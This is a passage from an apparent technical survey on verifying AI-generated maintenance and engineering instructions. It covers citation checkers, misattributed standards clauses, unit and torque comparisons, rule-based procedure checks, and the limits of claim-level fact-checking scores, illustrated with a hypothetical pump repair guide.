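| DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment classifier | 97% | 25% |

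The checkers differ mostly in how strict they are. Three of them give a continuous score. When Goo and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that these three caught the same share of unsupported claims, the three checkers raised similar numbers of false alarms.

The share of citations judged unsupported depends heavily on how strict the checker is. For the same AI-written answers, it was about 3% with the most lenient checker and up to 18% with the strictest. Goo and colleagues attribute much of the gap to strict checkers rejecting sound citations. That is plausible, but the error rates in the table can't be used to correct the figures. A classifier that wrongly flags 75% of supported claims would flag at least 75% of any set of citations, yet DeBERTa-NLI flagged 18% at most. It must wrongly flag a much smaller share of supported claims in these answers than in the labelled set, perhaps because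 the models paraphrase their sources closely. A checker's accuracy on one kind of text may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on another, such as maintenance manuals.

Goo and colleagues also show how to set a threshold that catches a chosen share of bad citations. They collect n citations known to be unsupported, sort them by the checker's estimate of the probability of support, and flag every new citation that scores no higher than the k-th lowest, where

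k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and α is the share of bad citations that a user will tolerate missing. With 25 known cases and α = 0.1, k is 24. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to take any of the 26 places in the combined ranking, so the rule catches it with a probability of at least 24/26, or 92%.

The guarantee holds only if the known cases resemble the new ones. In one test, the threshold was set using easy cases, which paired each claim with an unrelated passage from the same paper. The rule was meant to catch 90% of unsupported citations, but it caught 37% of the harder ones that people had labelled. For a pump procedure, the known cases should include near misses, such as a claim paired with the right section of the manual for a similar model.

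More recent judges catch most bad citations but still reject many good ones. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and sources from one long report, after planting errors in about 60% of the claims. One altered claim calls the Taylor series a finite sum but cites a relevant textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all the negations. They also rejected 18% to 47% of the claims that the sources supported. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per verdict as the cheapest, but the differences in their accuracy on support were within the margin of error.

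Given these figures, a rejected citation justifies reading the source but not deleting the step. The reference verdicts are not fully independent of the judges. A council of six models drafted them, and two of those models were also among the eight judges, although a person reviewed every verdict.

### Grades of misattribution

A citation can go wrong in several ways, and lawyers have sorted them more finely than engineers. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, worked with legal practitioners to classify the errors of AI agents on Chinese law. Four of their categories concern cited authority, and each has a counterpart in technical documents:

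| Error | Legal example | Counterpart in standards and manuals |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Article 1300 of a code with 1,260 articles | ISO 94417-2 in the pump guide |
| Misapplied content | An article on marital property, cited for marital debts | Section 6.4, cited for gasket reuse |
| Wrong rank or territory | A local regulation placed above a national statute | A recommendation presented as a requirement, or an American code applied to a plant in Germany |
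| Wrong paragraph | Paragraph 2 of an article, cited in place of paragraph 1 | The right torque table, but the row for a different bolt size |

An existence check finds only the first of these errors, unless the cited paragraph or table row also does not exist. Rank matters in standards because users must follow the normative parts to comply, while the informative parts only give guidance. A model that changes "should" to "shall" quotes the right clause but turns a recommendation into a requirement. Wang and colleagues include a related error in their test of Chinese standards, where an informative reference is listed among the normative ones.

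Zhou and colleagues have another category for quotations that leave out a qualification. Their example is a rule on when a loan contract takes effect, quoted without the words that limit it to contracts between natural persons. A maintenance guide would contain the same error if it quoted a manual's permission to reuse a gasket without the words that limit reuse to pressure tests.

These categories do not rank errors by the harm they do. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), which grades citations in scientific papers, treats an unrelated or contradicting source as a major error and a claim that overreaches its source as a minor one. In a procedure, the minor error can do more harm. Dropping a condition is overreach, but it may lead someone to run a pump with a gasket that won't hold, whereas an unrelated citation attached to a correct torque does no immediate damage. Citing the wrong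 part of a source can also be serious if that part is a row in a torque table, because the reader may apply the wrong torque.

Checking the final answer does not reveal these errors. When the legal agents answered multiple-choice and similar questions correctly, an average of 68% of their attempts still contained at least one legal error in the steps before the answer. That figure includes mistakes about doctrine, procedure and facts as well as citations. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions of this type that six other models had failed in every attempt, so everyday error rates are probably lower. A model identified the errors, and legal experts agreed with 86.9% of the decisions they reviewed.

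### A test on Hong Kong's fire code

The fire-code benchmark by Qiu and colleagues has 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions on the Code of Practice for Fire Safety in Buildings 2011. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and two architects and a fire engineer reviewed them, with two of the three checking each question. The 12 models tested received the questions without the text of the code.

When the prompt named Hong Kong's code, multiple-choice scores ranged from 66% for DeepSeek-7B to 90% for Grok-4, which could search the web. Removing any mention of Hong Kong lowered scores in 12 of 14 set-ups (two models ran both with and without extended reasoning), by at most about 6 percentage points. A model that isn't told where a building is may apply another place's rules.

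Architects and fire engineers graded open-ended answers from five set-ups without knowing which model had written them. Qiu and colleagues dropped 32 of the 100 questions because the experts disagreed so sharply on them. On the remaining 68, average accuracy ranged from 57.4 out of 100 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to 65.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. Clarity scores were higher, from 67.2 to 79.4. Agreement between raters was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some raters marked answers down because they knew an AI had written them.

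Qiu and colleagues also scored the answers with four standard measures of similarity to the reference answer. None correlated significantly with the experts' accuracy scores, though three correlated moderately with clarity. An answer can therefore use wording similar to the code's and still misstate it.

As with invented clauses, the averages do not show how often models misattribute a rule, because each answer gets only the score of the category that fits it best. The five set-ups also use models from 2025 or earlier. The result does show that even qualified readers interpret some provisions differently, so the text of a code won't settle every dispute.

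### How often search assistants' citations hold up

Assistants that search the web can read a source before citing it, but the pages they cite often don't support their statements. Onweller and colleagues gave 130 research questions to 14 models with web search. For the 11 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic. The share of statements that the cited page supported was lower, ranging from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5.

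As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, support from cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine information from more pages.

The true shares of supported statements are probably higher than the measured ones, because a model judged the citations, and Leung and colleagues found that such judges reject many sound citations. If a judge accepted 70% of supported statements and 5% of unsupported ones, a measured share of 50% would correspond to a true share of about 69%.

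Other studies give very different figures:

- *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that 40% to 68% of citations from three AI search engines were accurate. The engines often cited an irrelevant page even when they had found a supporting one.
- *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that 30% to 46% of claims had support in the citation attached to them. Some of the others rested on pages that the assistant had found but not cited.
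- *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 real citations by three models on biomedical questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7% and was the wrong paper in 15.9%.
- Rao and colleagues quote an earlier benchmark in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. They warn that such measures overestimate reliability if they assume that every cited address exists.

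Much of this spread comes from the counting rules. OpenBioRQ's result is 37% if only full support counts and 84% if partial support counts too. None of these studies covers standards or maintenance manuals, so they give a reason to check citations in engineering instructions but don't show how often those citations are wrong.

### Paywalls and editions

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires the source's text, but many standards are behind paywalls. Researchers treat unreadable sources in incompatible ways. *InsightRAG* (2026) counts a reference it can't verify as unsupported. *AstaBench* (2025) instructs its judge to count a reference as supporting the claim if only the title is available and looks relevant. *NitiBench+* excludes citations that can't be checked against its collection, including citations to sections of repealed laws whose text is missing from it.

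The treatment of sources the checker can't read can greatly change the support rate. Suppose a set of instructions has 100 citations, of which a checker can read 60 and finds that 45 hold up. The other 40 are paywalled standards with relevant titles. The support rate is 45% if unread sources count as unsupported, 85% if a relevant title counts as support, and 75% if unread sources are excluded. It is more honest to report 45 supported, 15 unsupported and 40 unread.

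Free summaries of a standard are a poor substitute for its text. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* lists the control numbers it cites from ISO/IEC 27001 as unverified because its author could reach only secondary summaries of the standard. When the author checked another reference, the citation was correct and the summary was wrong. The same review found incorrect clause numbers for ISO/IEC 42001 in seven rows of a table, although the standard's name and number were correct. A company that owns the standards can have an employee read the clauses.

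The checker must also read the right edition. Clauses can move or change between editions, so a checker who reads the wrong one may reject a correct citation or accept an outdated one. Amendments make this harder because a publisher may issue them separately, as with the 2024 amendment to ISO/IEC 27001:2022. It is safest to read the cited edition first, to see whether the attribution is accurate, and then the edition that applies to the machine, to see whether the rule still holds.

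### Cross-references, tables and drawings

Even in the right document, the cited clause may not contain the answer. A clause that reads "tighten to the values in Table 4" supports a torque only together with the table, its units and perhaps a footnote, and a checker that splits the document into short passages can separate all of these. *GEMS-RAG* (2026), a system for answering questions about engineering standards, keeps each paragraph together with its heading, page number and references to related sections, figures and tables. It also requires every identifier in an answer to match a real part of the document. This confirms that the cited part exists, but someone still has to read the table to check the torque.

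Drawings are harder to check against because there may be no sentence to compare. In *AssemblyLens*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to turn 34 illustrated furniture manuals into text that blind people can hear through a screen reader. Their software finds the parts in the drawings, links each part to its place in the assembly diagrams and then writes the instructions. The researchers checked each stage's output against the manual and corrected it before the next stage began.

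The first stage needed no correction for 32 of the 34 manuals, and the second needed none for 30. In three manuals, the model failed to track a part when the drawing changed perspective. In two, it linked a part to a blank area of the page.

At the final stage, the instructions for 31 manuals (91%) passed before any correction of the text. Two of the three failures contained statements absent from the manual. One said that the manual prohibited power drills and required the supplied hex key. The other told the user to get help turning a desk upright. Both additions are sensible advice and therefore easy to overlook, but the first also falsely attributes the advice to the manual. The third failure left out the need to tighten the locking nuts from above and below, which a check that starts from the generated statements would miss.

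The final stage worked from corrected parts and links, so the 91% does not measure what the software achieves alone. Because Liu and colleagues did not record which manuals failed at more than one stage, we know only that between four and nine manuals needed at least one correction. The software therefore handled 25 to 30 of the 34 (74% to 88%) without help.

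## Checking values, units, parts and tools

The torque for the pump cover is one number in the maker's manual, so a program can check it without judging prose if someone has put the maker's data into a form the program can read. That could be a table of torques, a tool list, a supplier's catalogue or a bill of materials, which lists a product's parts and their quantities. Comparing the numbers is easy, but making sure that the program compares the guide's value with the right entry is harder.

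### From a sentence to a comparison

The program first extracts each quantity as a record of three things: a number, a unit and what they apply to. For the pump guide these are 120, lb·ft and the cover bolts. It then converts the value to the manual's unit:

120 lb·ft × 1.356 N·m per lb·ft ≈ 163 N·m

Finally, the program compares the result with the range allowed for those bolts. The guide's torque is 36% above the manual's, so whether the program flags it depends on how wide that range is. The table compares a narrow range, within 5% of the manual's figure, with a wide one that might cover ordinary torques for bolts of about this size.

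| Error in the guide | Value in N·m | Range of 114 to 126 | Range of 50 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lb·ft in place of 120 N·m | 163 | Flagged | Passes |
| A slipped decimal point | 1,200 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Two swapped digits | 102 | Flagged | Passes |
| The right torque, given for the drain plug | 120 | Passes | Passes |

One wide range can serve many machines, but it catches only gross errors. *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, a 2026 test of how models handle numbers, found that Mistral Small 4 got 301 of 1,000 unit-conversion questions wrong, and 265 of those answers were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. A wide range would catch most errors of that size, but it could miss a confusion of lb·ft with N·m, which changes a torque by a factor of only 1.36. The last error in the table passes both ranges because the program checked the number against the entry for the cover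 bolts. To catch it, the program has to extract "drain plug" and look up that entry instead.

Extraction can itself introduce errors. *LLM-ADAM* (2026), a system for finding faults in 3D-printing files before printing, had three models extract 18 settings from each of 20 files. The best model's values differed from the manually recorded ones by 3.5% on average, and by 4.9% for the most important settings. These averages could come from a few large mistakes among many exact readings, and an error of 4.9% would use up almost all of the narrow range above.

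A value may be converted twice or not at all if the model and the software can both do the conversion. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system that reads values from physics graphs, one of which plotted the square of the quantity needed. Sometimes both took the square root and sometimes neither did, which caused errors of about eight orders of magnitude. The developers then had the model report the plotted values and name the quantity, and left the conversion to the software. The error for that graph fell to about 10%. For a maintenance guide, the model would similarly extract "120 lb·ft" exactly as written, and ordinary code would convert it once.

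### A rule check against a trained model

Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, tested such comparisons on operator manuals for farm machinery. The study planted errors in translations of two manuals, for a hay rake and a seed drill, into 24 languages. A simple program compared the numbers and units in each translated passage with those in the English version. It caught all 1,094 changed numbers and all 383 changed units, and flagged only 0.8% of the unaltered passages.

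The program also flagged 38% of 432 harmless edits, including every added thousands separator and every "Nm" rewritten as "N·m". It could not convert units, so it would have flagged 8.5 daN·m as different from 85 N·m. Better normalisation would remove many of these false alarms.

A small language model that Oksanen trained for the same task caught 85% of the changed numbers and 62% of the changed units. It missed every change from "Nm" to "N", which turns a torque into a force. Across three training runs, it caught between 4% and 55% of the numbers that had been made ten times smaller. Its training examples contained other changes, such as doubled numbers, and it seems to have learned to detect those more than to compare figures in general. The model caught 93% to 98% of errors in wording, such as a missing "not", which a comparison of numbers cannot detect, so the two methods complement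 each other. A larger model might do better on numbers.

An AI-written guide is harder to check than a translation. Each translated passage has a known English counterpart, but a guide may merge, split and reword the manual's steps, so the program first has to match entries to steps. In both cases, the program misses errors in the reference itself.

### Rules for maintenance procedures

Some checks test whether a procedure has the right structure, so they need no matching value. *Semantic Quality Assurance of Industrial Maintenance Procedures* (Woods, Hodkiewicz and French, 2024) presents a three-module workflow for this.

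The completeness module uses a GPT model to make implicit information explicit, such as the tool implied by "Tighten the bolts". The consistency module turns the procedure into short statements of the form "task – requires – tool" and checks them against an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and how they can relate. The ontology comes from an earlier paper, *An ontology for maintenance procedure documentation*. This module can find contradictions, such as an item classed as both a tool and a task if the ontology forbids that. This kind of reasoning treats missing information as unknown, so it does not normally count a gap as an error.

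The third module, for correctness, treats a gap as an error. It uses SHACL, a language for writing rules that data must satisfy. The rules can check that tasks come in the right order and that every procedure has at least one task. A company could add a rule that every tightening step must have a torque and a unit. The pump guide would pass that rule, because 120 lb·ft is a torque with a unit. Rules about structure find omissions and contradictions, but finding a false value requires the maker's data. The completeness module also adds the risk that the model will fill a gap with an invented tool.

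Woods and colleagues demonstrated the workflow on six procedures from iFixit, a website of repair guides. Six is enough to show that the modules work together, but too few to estimate how many errors they would catch in a company's procedures.

Later work has tried to make rules easier to write and to bring in the data earlier. *Automated Validation of Textual Constraints Against AutomationML via LLMs and SHACL* (2025) used a language model to translate three written rules for industrial automation data into SHACL. The logic of one translation was only "mostly correct". A faulty rule is worse than one faulty verdict because it affects every document the program checks, so an engineer should review each rule before use.

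Holvoet, van Bekkum and de Vries (2025), in *An Approach to Automated Instruction Generation with Grounding Using LLMs and RAG*, had a model write the steps for assembling a small robot. A program then identified the action each step described and added the tools, parts and warnings recorded for that action in a hand-built ontology. The model could not invent these additions, but the program could still match a step to the wrong action. After writing the correct steps, the model also sometimes continued with related but wrong ones until it reached its length limit. It was a compressed 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, and newer models may stop after the correct steps.

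### Writing assembly text from design data

A stricter approach gives the model only the facts it may use. *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (D'Souza, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that starts from a computer-aided design (CAD) file, which describes a product's parts and how they fit together. The system converts the file into a structured record of parts, quantities, materials and torques, and an ordinary algorithm works out the assembly order. For each step, the model receives only the relevant entries from the record and writes one sentence. The prompt tells the model to use the exact part names, quantities and torques and to add no other facts.

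Two automatic reviews follow. The first applies rules based on part names. For example, it flags a part called "bolt" if the record has no torque for it. In the second, a language model looks for missing safety information, ambiguous wording, missing part references and inconsistent quantities. A person must resolve the required flags before the software will export the manual.

D'Souza and colleagues report one run on a six-part assembly built into the software. The run skipped the step that reads a CAD file, so it did not test whether the software can build a correct record from a real design. The finished manual had the right part names in the steps inspected and correctly specified four M4 bolts at 2.5 N·m. But it also included an instruction to disconnect the power before fitting the motor bracket, a plain metal part, because the rule for electrical parts had matched the word "motor"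 in the bracket's name.

One success on six parts is too little evidence to estimate an error rate. The prompt also includes an instruction to give the exact torque, but a model can fail to follow it, and none of the name-based rules compares the torque in the finished sentence with the one in the record. A few lines of code could make that comparison for every step, but an error in the design data would still reach the manual.

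### Looking up parts, tools and software features

A program can look up every part and tool in a guide. Part numbers, like standard numbers, need an exact match because two sizes of gasket can differ by a single digit. The program should also compare quantities and check whether the maker has replaced a part number. A bill of materials usually leaves out workshop tools, so checking the Corvane clamp in the pump guide requires a separate search of tool lists and catalogues. If none lists it, the clamp is suspect but not proven false, since no catalogue covers every manufacturer.

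Such lookups are easier in software. Programmers build on libraries, which are packages of ready-made functions, and public registries list these packages. A program can often inspect a library directly to find the names of its functions and the inputs each one accepts. Static analysis tools use this information to find errors in code without running it.

Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods*, tested static analysis tools on Python code written by six models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and three small open models. According to the abstract, 8.1% to 40% of responses used nonexistent library features. A table for the three small models lists lower shares, from 5.4% to 22.2%, so the abstract's figures may be shares of the faulty responses rather than of all responses.

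The tools detected between 14% and 85% of these invented features, depending on the model and the set of tasks. They also raised many false alarms. For Pyright, generally the most sensitive of the static tools, between 28% and 95% of flagged responses contained an error.

Detection figures can also include cases where a tool flags a faulty program for the wrong reason. Miranda-Pena and colleagues reviewed about 200 failures from each set of tasks by hand to separate out these cases, and judged how many failures any static method could plausibly catch.

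| Set of tasks | Flagged by a static tool | Flagged for the right reason | Within reach of static analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| Odex | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The tools could improve by better tracking how data changes as a program runs. Other failures depend on something outside the code, so the tools cannot detect them. For example, a function may fail only because a column in the user's file mixes text and numbers. Sometimes the request does not specify what kind of data to expect. Some failures also came from the benchmark's own test code, and unclear requests accounted for about a third of the failures in Odex and BigCodeBench. The ceilings in the table may therefore be too low for features that a model actually invented.

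These results suggest limits for lookups in engineering, where records are usually less complete. Invented items may also be a smaller problem than inaccurate statements. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of AI-written software documentation, found fabricated content such as invented commands in 6.1% of submissions, but technical inaccuracies in 36.6%. One submission described the default behaviour of Helm 4, a tool for installing software on clusters of computers. The default applied only to new installations, but the submission's opening statement extended it to upgrades of existing ones. Searching for the feature's name would not reveal this error, because the feature exists.

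### When the right value depends on conditions

Values in engineering often have similar conditions attached. The tightening torque T of a bolt is roughly

T = K × F × d

where F is the clamping force, d is the bolt's diameter and K depends mainly on friction. Suppose K is 0.20 for dry threads and 0.15 for oiled ones. Tightening an oiled bolt to 120 N·m then produces the same clamping force as tightening a dry one to 160 N·m. A guide could therefore copy the manual's torque exactly, add a drop of oil that the manual does not mention, and overload the joint almost as much as the unit error does. To catch this, the record must include the condition "dry threads", and the program must check the guide's other steps for oil.

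The correct value also depends on the machine's variant and the manual's edition. If a guide for a small pump gives the torque for a larger model in the same series, a program that checks only whether the figure appears somewhere in the manual will accept it. Each entry should therefore include a model, a range of serial numbers and a revision date. If the guide does not identify the machine, the program should report that it cannot check the value.

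A formula can replace the table when conditions vary continuously. *MillBill* (2026), a system that plans the machining of metal parts, calculates its reference values for each job. Cutting speed depends on the workpiece and tool materials, the feed depends on the cutter's diameter, and the machine limits the available power. The system also flags conflicts with general guidelines, such as a hole that is too deep for its diameter.

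Even without a trusted record, a program can test whether the values in an instruction are consistent with each other. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues, 2025) illustrates machining errors with a model's advice to drill an 8 mm hole before cutting a ¼-inch thread. The thread's outer diameter is 6.35 mm, so the screw would drop through the hole. A rule that the hole must be narrower than the thread would catch this error even if the program had no record of the correct drill size.

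*NeSySpec* (Basciano, Antenori and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to aircraft specifications. Its system learns from real records how closely values such as masses and dimensions follow known physical relations, then flags records that break the pattern. It identified the violated relation in 94.2% of deliberately corrupted records for aircraft absent from its training data. In a separate set of altered records, it identified the changed value in 59.3% of cases, compared with 30.6% for a standard method that looks for the fewest changes that would restore consistency. Finding the wrong value is harder because a conflict between two figures does not show which one is false. The system could also miss a complete set of figures from the wrong aircraft variant, since they would agree with one another.

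### Tests of model-written values

Two studies tested how often models produce the right values for manufacturing, and their results differ on whether retrieval helps. Hoang and colleagues asked models about drill sizes, feeds and cutting speeds. In one question, models had to choose the feed for drilling a particular stainless steel from four options, ranging from 0.0005 to 0.003 inches per revolution. Retrieving facts from machining documents raised a small Llama model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 25 percentage points, matching that of the much larger GPT-4o.

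In *Closed-loop weld lobe development in resistance spot welding using large language models*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found no consistent gain from retrieval when models proposed settings for resistance spot welding. This process joins metal sheets by pressing them together and passing a current through them. Too little current or time leaves a weak joint, and too much expels molten metal. The researchers took 11 sets of acceptable currents and times from published studies, described each material and machine to three models, and asked for a current and a time. Each model made 33 proposals without retrieval and 33 with it. In a separate test, the models revised a setting that had just failed.

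| Model | Acceptable without retrieval | Acceptable with retrieval | Failed settings corrected in one attempt, without retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 0% | 3.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27.3% | 24.2% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 27.3% | 33.3% | 15.9% |

Retrieval changed each model's result by only one or two proposals out of 33. The findings probably disagree because the document collections differed. Hoang and colleagues had GPT-4o write the questions from the same documents that their system later searched, so the collection contained the answers. Yang and colleagues excluded the four studies that gave the correct settings, so only general welding papers could be retrieved. Retrieval can supply a value if the collection covers the specific job, but papers on related jobs may not help.

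A range check would have caught some of the bad welding proposals. GPT-5.6 suggested a weld time of 900 milliseconds for a joint that the original researchers had tested only from 300 to 500. But for most joints its times were within the tested range. Its currents tended to be too high, while Claude's were often too low. When asked to predict the results of different settings, the models correctly predicted weak welds at low currents and expelled metal at high ones. Their predictions changed little with the force on the electrodes, although the acceptable current depends on it.

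The models did much better once they could learn from trials. Yang and colleagues let them choose 30 trial welds, one at a time, and then predict the full range of acceptable currents. They scored each prediction by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true ranges by the total span the two covered, so a perfect match scores 1. Average scores were between 0.13 and 0.19 before any trials. After the trials, they were 0.70 for Gemma, 0.82 for GPT-5.6 and 0.90 for Claude. The simulation used for the trials was built from published data and left out worn electrodes and the ordinary variation between welds, so real welding would probably need more trials. Welding engineers also rely on trials and repeat them when the material or equipment changes, so a checker may have no correct value to look up until someone has made the welds.

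## Automated fact-checking of individual claims and its limits

A checker can look up torque values and part numbers because some record lists them. Most sentences in a guide aren't listed in any record, so the checker has to compare them with the prose of a manual or another source. Automatic fact-checkers do this by breaking a text into small claims and looking for evidence on each one.

### The supported share

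Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out the method that most later checkers follow. A language model splits a text into atomic facts, meaning short sentences that each carry one piece of information. A search program finds passages about each fact in a trusted source, and a language model decides whether the passages support it. The score is

supported share = claims that the source supports ÷ all claims

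Whole sentences are too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in their test mixed supported and unsupported facts.

For that test, the researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to check every claim against Wikipedia. The annotators found support for 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for well-documented people to 16% for the most obscure, and all three systems did worse towards the end of a text. Engineering instructions would probably also be less accurate for an obscure pump and towards the end of a long procedure.

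Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic versions. They report an error below 2 percentage points relative to the annotators' score, but no single version achieved this for all three systems. One version came within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT but was 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI. The overall score can also be accurate when individual verdicts are wrong, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. As a checker, ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller model did but often gave a less accurate overall score, because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts. Someone correcting a maintenance guide needs correct verdicts on individual steps, so an accurate overall score is little help.

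The score assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly fit these assumptions. Engineering instructions fit them less well. Experts disagreed sharply about some provisions of Hong Kong's fire code. A wrong torque value does more harm than the wrong cloth but lowers the score by the same amount. A service bulletin can also contradict the manual.

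### SAFE and later checkers

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia, so it can check texts on any subject that the web covers. It sends five queries for each claim and reads the snippets on the results pages. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), these snippets may lack the context needed for a correct verdict. In one case, repetitive snippets led SAFE to accept the claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. For an engineering question, a snippet might give a torque without showing which pump it applies to.

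Newer checkers are designed to improve both the splitting and the searching. FActScore and SAFE check each claim independently, which repeats searches and leaves out the links between claims. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims, reuses the evidence it finds, and searches only when its model's confidence is too low to judge a claim directly. This reduces the number of searches but is risky for an obscure pump, where the model can have high confidence in a wrong answer. *ElementCheck* (2026) addresses the errors that splitting introduces by adjusting how finely it checks each sentence to the sentence's complexity.

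*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth, and it describes the evidence on whether splitting helps as mixed. Results for arithmetic are more encouraging. The survey cites VeriFin, a program that compares financial claims with filed accounts and uses a logic solver for the calculation. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while rival methods accepted between 6 and 92. Similar checks suit torques and part counts, but not a sentence about how to seat a gasket.

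### Noticing an error and locating it

A checker that reports "this guide contains an error" leaves someone to find it. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, measured noticing and locating separately. (They are not the group behind the fire-code test.) Their benchmark, HaluCheck, has about 42,000 pairs of sound and altered texts in English and Chinese. One altered text, for example, gives Samsung televisions the operating system that LG uses. The researchers tested 14 models on a balanced sample. These are some of the results for English texts about real subjects:

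| Model | Accuracy on whether the text has an error | Location score | Located errors that it corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 73.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 60.1% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 47.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 42.9% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8% | 23.7% | 21.1% |

The location score, F1, combines the share of planted errors that a model marked with the share of its marks that were right. The first two columns are not directly comparable, because guessing earns 50% on the first and close to nothing on the second. An answer of "uncertain" also earns half a point in the first column, so GPT-5 Mini scored 65.3% there despite giving the right verdict for only about 38% of the texts. Even so, most of these models would often give a technician a warning but no reliable indication of which step to fix.

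Five Qwen3 models were better at detecting, locating and correcting errors when they could search the web. Search generally helped more than having them reason at length first, and the weaker models gained the most. Newer models may do better without help than these did.

Another part of HaluCheck uses records of AI agents at work, which resemble procedures because later steps depend on earlier ones. The best accuracy in English was 72.4%. In Chinese, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 64.6%, and the other 13 models scored between 46% and 55%, about the same as guessing. The planted errors in the ordinary texts were misattributed facts, changed numbers and invented details, so the results on those texts don't show whether a model would detect missing information.

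### Turning commands into claims

Fact-checkers check claims, but a procedure consists mostly of commands. "Tighten the cover bolts to 120 N·m" is neither true nor false, so a checker first has to rewrite it as a claim, which can be done in at least two ways.

| Rewriting | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A claim about the source | The manual tells the reader to tighten the cover bolts to 120 N·m. | The manual |
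| A claim about the effect: under condition C, doing A achieves B | With the gasket seated and the threads dry, tightening the cover bolts to 120 N·m seals the cover. | A test, a calculation or a manual that gives its reasons |

The claim about the source is easier to check, but confirming it shows only that the guide copied the manual correctly. The claim about the effect is closer to what the technician needs to know, but manuals usually give instructions without explaining what each one achieves, so a checker may find no evidence for many sound steps.

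The second form also requires whoever rewrites the command to add a condition and a purpose, since the original has neither. If a model adds "with the threads dry", the claim may be true even though the guide never warns the reader about oil. The checker then approves a better instruction than the one the technician will follow. To prevent this, the program should take conditions only from the guide. If the guide gives none, the claim should cover every condition the technician might meet, and the checker should reject it if the manual restricts the torque to dry threads.

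When an instruction is reworded as a claim for checking, the purpose stated in the claim also affects the result. "Tightening the bolts to 163 N·m holds the cover on" may be true, at least for a while, even though the torque is too high. Vague instructions also pass easily, because "Tighten the bolts firmly" becomes "the bolts need to be tight", which any manual supports.

Rewriting commands as separate claims can also lose information. A command's place in the list shows when to carry it out, and this order is lost when each claim stands alone. The difference between "must" and "may" also disappears if both become "the technician tightens the bolts". A checker should therefore store the step number and the strength of the command with each claim.

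### A perfect score for a dangerous guide

Suppose someone corrects every error in the pump guide except the missing pressure release. A program splits the corrected guide into 24 claims, and the manual supports them all. The supported share is 100%, but a technician who follows the guide could open a pump that is still under pressure.

A second guide contains the same 24 correct claims, adds the step of releasing the pressure, and makes one false remark about the colour of the gasket. It scores 25/26, or 96%, which is lower than the first guide's 100% even though the second guide is safer. This happens because the score covers only the claims a text contains and doesn't penalise missing steps.

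Min and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their example, a biography of Mary I of England says she was excluded from the line of succession but never explains how she returned to it, though she became queen. They suggest publishing the average number of facts alongside the score. That would help identify a model that writes very little, but the two pump guides have 24 and 26 claims, and that difference does not show which one omits a vital step.

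SAFE's developers tried to account for missing content with a target number of facts, K. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives the usual formula for the recall part, where S is the number of supported claims:

recall up to K = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of this recall figure and the share of claims that are supported. With K = 24, the dangerous guide still scores 100%. With K = 30, its recall drops to 80% and its F1@K to 89%, but adding six true remarks about the pump's paint and packaging would bring both back to 100%. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) describes such preset targets as coarse and potentially unreliable.

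### Order, conditions and alternatives

A guide can also contain every required step and still fail because of an error in how its claims fit together. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested this in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They split each summary into events, shuffled them and had a model write a new account in the false order. A checker had to score the true summary above the false one. FActScore had an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. The best method they tested, GPT-4o mini reading the whole text at once, reached 0.64.

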